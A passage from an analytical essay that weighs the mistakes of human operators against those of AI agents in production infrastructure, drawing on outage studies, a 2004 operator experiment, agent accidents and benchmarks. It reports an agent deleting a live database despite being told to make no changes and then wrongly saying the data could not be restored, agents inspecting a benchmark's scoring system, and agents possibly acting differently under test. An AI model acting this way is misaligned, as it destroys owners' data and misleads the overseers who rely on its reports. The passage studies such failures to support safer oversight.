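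Replacing the model also fixes only part of the problem. Claude Sonnet 5.5 no longer caused harm in five of the rebuilt accidents that at least four earlier models had repeated, but it still caused harm in others. The next model could repeat an old mistake, so a company should rerun its past accidents as tests before every model change. Google's claim therefore holds for limits outside the model, if someone keeps them up to date, but only weakly for what the model has learned.

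One benefit of volume is that it exposes rare faults sooner. An agent that sends 1,500 risky commands a year will reveal a one-in-1,500 fault after about a year, while Maya would need a century. If the company finds the fault in a rehearsal or can undo the damage, it learns about the fault with little harm.

### How much time is there to stop a command?

Speed lets an agent send more commands, which the model's *N* already includes. It can also increase the damage from a mistake under way. If a process destroys things at a steady pace, the loss is the number destroyed per minute times the minutes until somebody stops it, up to everything the process can reach.

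Atlassian's accident shows how the timing works. Its script deleted 883 sites one after another in 23 minutes, or about 38 a minute if the pace was steady. Atlassian recorded when people reacted:

| Time on 5 April 2022 (UTC) | What happened | Sites a stop would have saved |
|---|---|---|
| 7:46 a.m. | A customer opened the first support ticket. | About 576, or 65% |
| 8:01 a.m. | The script finished. | 0 |
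| 8:17 a.m. | Atlassian declared a major incident. | 0 |
| 8:53 a.m. | Staff linked the ticket to the script. | 0 |

A stop at the first ticket could have saved roughly two thirds of the sites, but only if the person reading it had known at once which script to stop. In practice that took another 67 minutes. An agent that deleted all the sites in 23 seconds would have done no more damage than the script did in 23 minutes, because both finish long before anyone understands the problem. A slower run would have made a difference. If the script had taken about three hours and 36 minutes, staff could still have saved two thirds of the sites at 8:53. (Fewer deletions per minute might also have delayed the first complaint, so this is a rough estimate.)

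A single destructive command may run too fast for anyone to react in time, even when a person issues it. GitLab's engineer stopped the deletion almost as soon as the mistake was clear, but it was already too late. PocketOS lost its volume in nine seconds.

Watching an agent work is therefore a weak defence against one bad command, though it can limit a series of them. Anthropic reports that the median Claude Code turn, measured from when Claude starts working until it stops, lasts about 45 seconds, long enough for five deletions at nine seconds each. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted over 45 minutes, long enough for 300. New users interrupt about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%, often only to add information or because Claude is slow.

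A company can slow down commands to give people more time to react. One of Perot and Schulman's rules lets programs retire at most 1% of a data centre's traffic-distributing machines per hour. Under a similar rule, by 8:53 Atlassian would have lost about 11 sites instead of 883. Removing an old app would have taken about four days, which seems acceptable for a job that wasn't urgent. The limit has to apply to all agents combined, since 100 agents that may each delete 1% an hour can delete everything in an hour. Perot and Schulman also describe automatic braking, which stops further changes if recent ones caused trouble. Braking depends on monitoring to detect the trouble, which Atlassian's monitoring failed to do.

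Rate limits don't help when a single command can delete all the data. PocketOS had one production volume, so one deletion was enough to lose it. In such cases, only a delay before the deletion becomes permanent gives people time to react.

Speed doesn't make a command more likely to be wrong unless the agent skips a pause in which a person would have noticed the error. Otherwise, it raises the number of catastrophes only by letting the agent issue risky commands more often, and it makes each catastrophe worse only when a slower process would have left time to stop it. The company should set an agent's limits according to how quickly staff can react. If a drill shows that Maya's colleagues need 75 minutes to trace a complaint to an agent, the company should limit how much an agent can destroy in that time.

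## What has been measured about the mistakes of operators and agents

The figures for Maya's company are invented. To replace them with real ones, a company would have to know how many risky commands its operators and agents send, and how many are wrong. Most published figures measure something else, such as the share of outages that began with a change to the system.

### How many outages begin with a change?

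Liu, Scott and colleagues report in *CAPA* that management operations caused at least 58% of the outages in Google's cluster networks since 2018. A cluster network connects the machines in a data centre, and a management operation is a deliberate change to that network, such as a repair or a software upgrade. Google counts an outage when test traffic shows losses or delays above a set limit.

The share of outages that operators cause could be much lower than 58%, because software starts many of these operations. In one near miss, a bug changed Google's plan of how every cluster network should look, and automatic systems began a huge number of operations to make the networks match. Other outages are hard to attribute to either people or software. In one, somebody entered the wrong data centre for some new racks, and a program responded by deleting existing switches from the plan so that it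 could add them back with new locations. Before it had added them back, a second program detected that they were missing and shut down a large number of live switches.

Liu and colleagues also report that an average cluster network has a hardware repair every 35 minutes and an upgrade or capacity change a few times a month. That comes to about 15,000 operations a year, almost all of them repairs. Postmortems lack this count, which is needed to work out how many operations there are for each outage. Outsiders still can't calculate that ratio, because the paper gives the number of outages only relative to the 2018 level.

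The risk can vary greatly from year to year. Adjusted for the size of Google's network, there were 2.36 times as many incidents in 2019 as in 2018, and only 0.27 times as many in 2022 as in 2018. Each incident was an operation that caused a cluster network to lose at least 5% of its test traffic for five minutes or more. A single outage in 2019 accounts for 73% of the total duration of incidents over the five years. A company that started measuring such a network in 2020 would have thought it much safer than a company that started in 2018.

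Liu and colleagues credit most of the improvement to CAPA, a software layer that every network change must pass through. It limits how many changes run at once and ensures that traffic has moved away from a device before anyone alters it. They judge that CAPA prevented or mitigated 84% of the outages that operations triggered from 2018 to 2022, or would have done so.

Czapiński and Wolafka's estimate for Zero Touch Prod was only about 13%, but the two figures have different denominators. The 84% covers only network outages that Google already knew had begun with an operation, while the 13% covers all outages in Zero Touch Prod's scope. The slides don't give the sample size for the 13%. Both figures are also retrospective judgements by people at Google about what the company's own safeguards would have done.

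*Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) reports a much higher figure from a survey by the Uptime Institute, which studies data centres. In the survey, 92% of 220 respondents said human error had contributed to significant outages at their organisation in the past three years. Those respondents were split almost evenly over whether its contribution was minor, moderate or major.

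That is a share of respondents, not of outages, although Donnellan and colleagues elsewhere turn it into "nine out of 10 outages". An organisation where human error played a part in one outage in ten could give the same answer as one where it played a part in all ten. The survey's definition of human error is also so broad that it is hard to think of an outage it would exclude. It includes ignoring a procedure, which was the most common form, but also having a bad procedure or too few staff.

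Oppenheimer, Ganapathi and Patterson's older study, *Why Do Internet Services Fail, and What Can Be Done About It?*, examined failures at three large internet services. Operator error caused 19% to 36% of the failures, depending on the service, and was the biggest single cause at two of the three. We can't tell from these figures how many commands the operators got right.

### An experiment with 21 operators

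Nagaraja, Oliveira and colleagues (2004), in *Understanding and Dealing with Operator Mistakes in Internet Services*, did count the successful work. They put 21 volunteers in charge of a test auction site modelled on eBay, with eight servers and a program that imitated customers. Fourteen of the volunteers were graduate students, five were professional programmers and two worked in computer operations. Each had a diagram of the system, written instructions and a display of how many requests the site was handling.

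In 43 runs, the volunteers made 42 mistakes, 19 of which reduced the number of requests the site could handle.

| Task | Runs | Average time | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add an application server | 14 | 1 hour | Twelve operators made mistakes. Five of them shut down both web servers at once, which took the site offline. |
| Move the database to a faster machine | 8 | 2 hours 20 minutes | Three operators left the whole site unable to work. |
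| Upgrade a web server | 5 | About 2 hours | Some operators left the new server unable to pass on customers' requests. |
| Repair a web server that had crashed | 8 | 1 hour 20 minutes | Only two operators fixed it, and all eight made mistakes. One stopped the site completely. |
| Repair application servers that had frozen | 4 | 1 hour 30 minutes | All four fixed the fault, but one crashed a working server on the way. |
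| Find a failing disk | 4 | About 2 hours for those who failed | Three of the four operators, all experts, never found it. |

Going by these descriptions, operators took down the whole site in at least nine of the 43 runs, about one in five. None of the mistakes in the paper destroyed data.

Experience helped less than one might expect, partly because the experts got the hardest tasks. Two of them saw error messages from the failing disk and ignored them. Other operators trusted error messages too much, and followed suggestions in the logs to raise a limit without checking whether the limit was the real problem. People often complain that AI agents do the same.

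One mistake per run probably overstates the error rate of an experienced team working on its own systems. Most of the volunteers were students, none of them knew the site well, and mistakes had no consequences for them. The tools they used are also more than twenty years old, and software now does a lot of this work.

The result is a rate per run, and a run could contain many commands. However, the test system recorded every command, and Nagaraja and colleagues published the recordings. Somebody could mark the risky commands in them and calculate the share that was wrong. That would give a measured value for the *e* in the rate model, at least for one group of people in 2004.

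### Four agent accidents since July 2025

There is no similar record for agents working in real companies, only a growing number of anecdotes. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) lists irreversible actions on production systems by agents including Replit, Claude Code, Cursor and Google's Gemini CLI.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs the software community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's agent. He had told it to stop making changes, but it deleted the contents of the live database. It then wrongly told him that the data couldn't be restored.

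In early 2026, Alexey Grigorev was moving a website into the cloud account that also ran DataTalks.Club, his data course site. Claude Code was helping him use Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources according to a file that lists them. Grigorev wanted to remove some duplicates, but the agent ran the command that deletes everything on the list, using a list that described the live site.

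The July 2026 accident involved a personal website. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, retells the developer's account from Reddit. Claude Opus 5 was connected directly to the live database and ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's structure. The command empties and rebuilds a scratch database to make the comparison, and the agent gave it the live database's address as the scratch one.

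The fourth accident, in October 2026, destroyed the finished edit of a season of the Swedish version of *The Challenge*, a TV competition. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* relies on unnamed sources of the newspaper *Aftonbladet*. They said that an agent with access to the production server had deleted it. (In television, a "production server" may simply be where editors keep their work, so it isn't necessarily a live system in the sense used here.)

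| Accident | Access the agent had | Did anyone ask for the deletion? | What the owner recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Could change the live database | No, and the owner had told it to make no changes | The data, by rolling the database back |
| DataTalks.Club, early 2026 | The owner's access to his cloud account | Only of duplicates | The data, about a day later, from a copy that AWS found |
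| Personal website, July 2026 | Direct access to the live database, with permission to run commands and fix its structure | No | Much of the data, from backups and other sources |
| *The Challenge*, October 2026 | The server holding the edit, including permission to delete files | Unknown | Only the raw footage, because the backup had failed |

In the second and third cases, the agent ran a command that might have been fine elsewhere on the wrong target, much like GitLab's engineer in 2017. It doesn't seem to have decided to delete the live data. The command in the July case is especially easy to misjudge because "diff" sounds harmless, as did Facebook's command to assess its backbone's capacity.

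The *Challenge* case is the least certain. TV4, the channel that commissioned the show, investigated and blamed "the human factor", not AI. That could mean a person gave the agent a wrong order, gave it too much access, or deleted the files without an agent. Amazon's explanation of the Cost Explorer disruption left similar questions open.

The first three cases are also not evidence that owners usually get their data back. Somebody chose to write about these accidents, and a company that loses customers' data for good may prefer to say nothing.

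### What the incident collections count

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, one of several collections of such incidents, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells security products for AI, including one called Agent Guardian, so it benefits if companies worry about their agents and has a reason to count generously. The cases may all be genuine, but the figure shouldn't persuade anyone who hasn't looked at them individually.

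The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has a much larger collection of 698 cases, but it looked for posts on X about AI systems that seemed to deceive their users or work against their instructions. The collection could therefore include an agent that lied about finishing a task but deleted nothing, and it probably leaves out any that deleted the wrong disk because someone told them to.

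*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 207 reports of agents harming or leaking files, including deliberate exploits as well as accidents. Overwriting, which soft delete doesn't protect against, was slightly more common than deletion (44% against 39%). In 42% of the reports, the harm reached files outside the project the agent was working on. Among the reports that made clear whether recovery was possible, 40% involved permanent loss, and in more than half of those the owner lost everything.

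*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) found data loss in 31.1% of the failures it collected, which its figures imply is roughly 170 of about 546. These figures are weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that failures by agents are "highly destructive", because people report a deleted database but forget a failed command they fixed in a minute. If users reported every small failure, the share involving data loss would surely fall.

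Like postmortems, these collections lack a denominator. To get a rate, we would need

rate = reported accidents / (share of accidents that people report × number of risky commands).

Suppose Cyera's 188 cases are one tenth of all such accidents, which would make the total 1,880. If agents sent 10 million risky commands in that time, about one in 5,300 caused an accident. If they sent a billion, about one in 530,000 did. Maya's agent breaks even with her at one in 50,000, so it would fall short of break-even at the first rate and easily beat it at the second, even though the collection contains the same 188 cases either way.

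For the same reason, a rising count doesn't show that agents are getting more dangerous. If the number of accidents doubles in a year while agents do four times as much work, the number of accidents per unit of work has halved. Adding the collections together doesn't help either, since a famous accident like Replit's may appear in all of them.

### Data that include the uneventful runs

The best field data on agents' ordinary work come from Anthropic. About 8,000 of the nearly one million tool calls it studied appeared irreversible. The data don't measure how often the agents were wrong, since most of those 8,000 calls may have been what the customer wanted.

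Anthropic would have trouble finding the mistakes among these calls. It sees individual calls and can't follow an agent's work from beginning to end, so it may never learn that a customer needed the data an agent deleted. Privacy rules prevent its staff from reading the underlying records. It also can't reliably tell real work from tests, and it suspects that many of the most alarming calls were tests.

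Even a small share of irreversible calls can affect many tasks. If every task took 50 calls, and each call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, about a third of tasks would include at least one irreversible call. But these calls are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work, such as sending messages, so the true share of tasks is likely lower.

The same data suggest that people supervise agents less on harder work. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, and in 67% of calls on the most complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none. If agents also make more mistakes on difficult tasks, their average error rate will understate the rate on those tasks, where a company most needs to know it.

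Experiments can record uneventful runs as well as mistakes. *InfraBench* (2026) gives agents infrastructure tasks, such as repairing a damaged database, and has logs of 515 attempts by 18 combinations of model and software. Its reviewers looked for seven kinds of risky action and flagged 27 instances. In 22 of these, the agent was examining the system that scored the test, mostly during one database task.

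Only three of the flagged actions were destructive file operations. They included deleting the live data of one copy of a Cassandra database, and wiping a machine to force it to rejoin its group after a network fault. Cassandra normally keeps copies of its data on several machines, so an experienced operator might also delete one copy after checking that the others were complete. Whether an agent made that check matters more than the deletion itself.

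*InfraBench* reports three destructive actions in 515 attempts, or about one in 170, but warns against treating its counts as a risk rate. The reviewers recorded what they flagged but did not keep a complete record of what they cleared, so an attempt without a flag could contain an unnoticed destructive command.

These results and those of the auction-site experiment don't show whether agents or operators are more careful, because the two studies used different tasks, systems and definitions of a mistake. Operators took down the whole site in at least nine of 43 runs, while agents did something destructive to files three times in 515 attempts, a rate about 36 times lower. But if we count only deleted data, operators look safer, with no cases in 43 runs, although that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

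Vague instructions are common in operations and need a different test. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* introduces UnderSpecBench, which gives agents operations tasks with incomplete instructions and checks whether they stay on the intended target and within the scope of the request. This comes closer to measuring the unrequested actions that worry companies. Because each task is a separate trial, the results also show how often agents fail, which a list of accidents can't.

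The rate from any such test depends on how its designers chose the tasks. Wang and colleagues recreated known accidents, so their agents faced a dangerous situation every time. This is a good way to test whether a new model repeats an old mistake, but the resulting rate would greatly overstate how often an agent causes harm in an ordinary week.

### What a fair comparison would look like

None of these studies compares people and agents on the same tasks with the same permissions. Researchers could do so by adapting the auction-site experiment, replacing the site with a modern service that still has only simulated customers.

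Professional operators and agents would each work on a fresh copy of the service, with the same instructions, tools, credentials and time. They would have an operator's full role in half of the runs and a role limited to the task in the other half. This would show whether narrow permissions prevent more damage by agents than by people.

Most of the tasks should be ordinary, or everyone will expect a trap. Some should copy real accidents, for example by including a mislabelled disk, a working credential next to one that fails, or a list of identifiers that refer to the wrong thing. In a few, the instruction itself should be wrong. A good operator would stop and ask, so someone must be available to answer, and must give people and agents the same answers.

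Reviewers would score the logs without knowing whether a person or an agent had sent the commands. The logs would have no times in them, since an agent's speed would give it away. For each run, the reviewers would count the risky commands, the wrong ones, and the ones nobody had asked for. They would also record whether the service went down, what data was lost, and whether the participant finished the task. Without that last measure, an agent that refused to do anything would get a perfect score.

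The number of runs depends on how rare the mistakes are. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates, *p₁* and *p₂*, at the usual 5% level of significance, each group needs about

*n* = 7.84 × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₁* − *p₂*)²

independent runs. If people took the service down in 21% of runs, as in 2004, and agents in 10%, that would be about 166 runs each. At an hour and a half per run, the operators would need around 250 hours, which a large company could easily afford. If the rates were 2% and 1%, each group would need about 2,300 runs, and the operators' share would be about two years of full-time work for one person.

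Running the agents could cost little, but copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes, so researchers would learn less from 166 attempts at six tasks than from one attempt at each of 166 tasks. The study would therefore need many different tasks, and preparing them would probably be the largest expense.

The study would also measure behaviour in a test. People may be careless when nothing is at stake, or unusually careful because somebody is watching. Agents may also behave differently if they notice the test, and the agents in *InfraBench* sometimes looked for how it scored them. So the study could show whether agents make more or fewer mistakes than people under the same conditions, but not how many mistakes to expect in production.

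A randomised trial in production would avoid this problem but isn't realistic. Liu and colleagues considered one for CAPA and concluded that Google's customers wouldn't accept it. They also expected it to take several years, because a few very large outages account for so much of the damage.

A company can learn more quickly from commands that its checks refuse. If every change has to pass through one layer, as in CAPA, that layer can count the requests from people and from agents, and how many of each it refuses. Czapiński and Wolafka suggest tracking the number of refusals as a measure of safety. Dividing each group's refusals by its number of risky requests would show how often that group tries something the check flags as dangerous.

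Refusals are far more common than catastrophes, so the company could measure the agent's mistakes without waiting for a disaster. If the checks refused 2% of risky requests, Maya's agent would have about 30 refusals a year. This measure is imperfect because some refusals are false alarms and the checks may miss the worst mistakes. Reviewing a random sample of approved commands would catch some of the missed mistakes.

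Maya would be harder to measure than her agent because, with 15 risky commands a year, she would have about one refusal every three years. The company would have to pool a year of records from 100 operators like her to get as many risky commands as her agent sends in a year.
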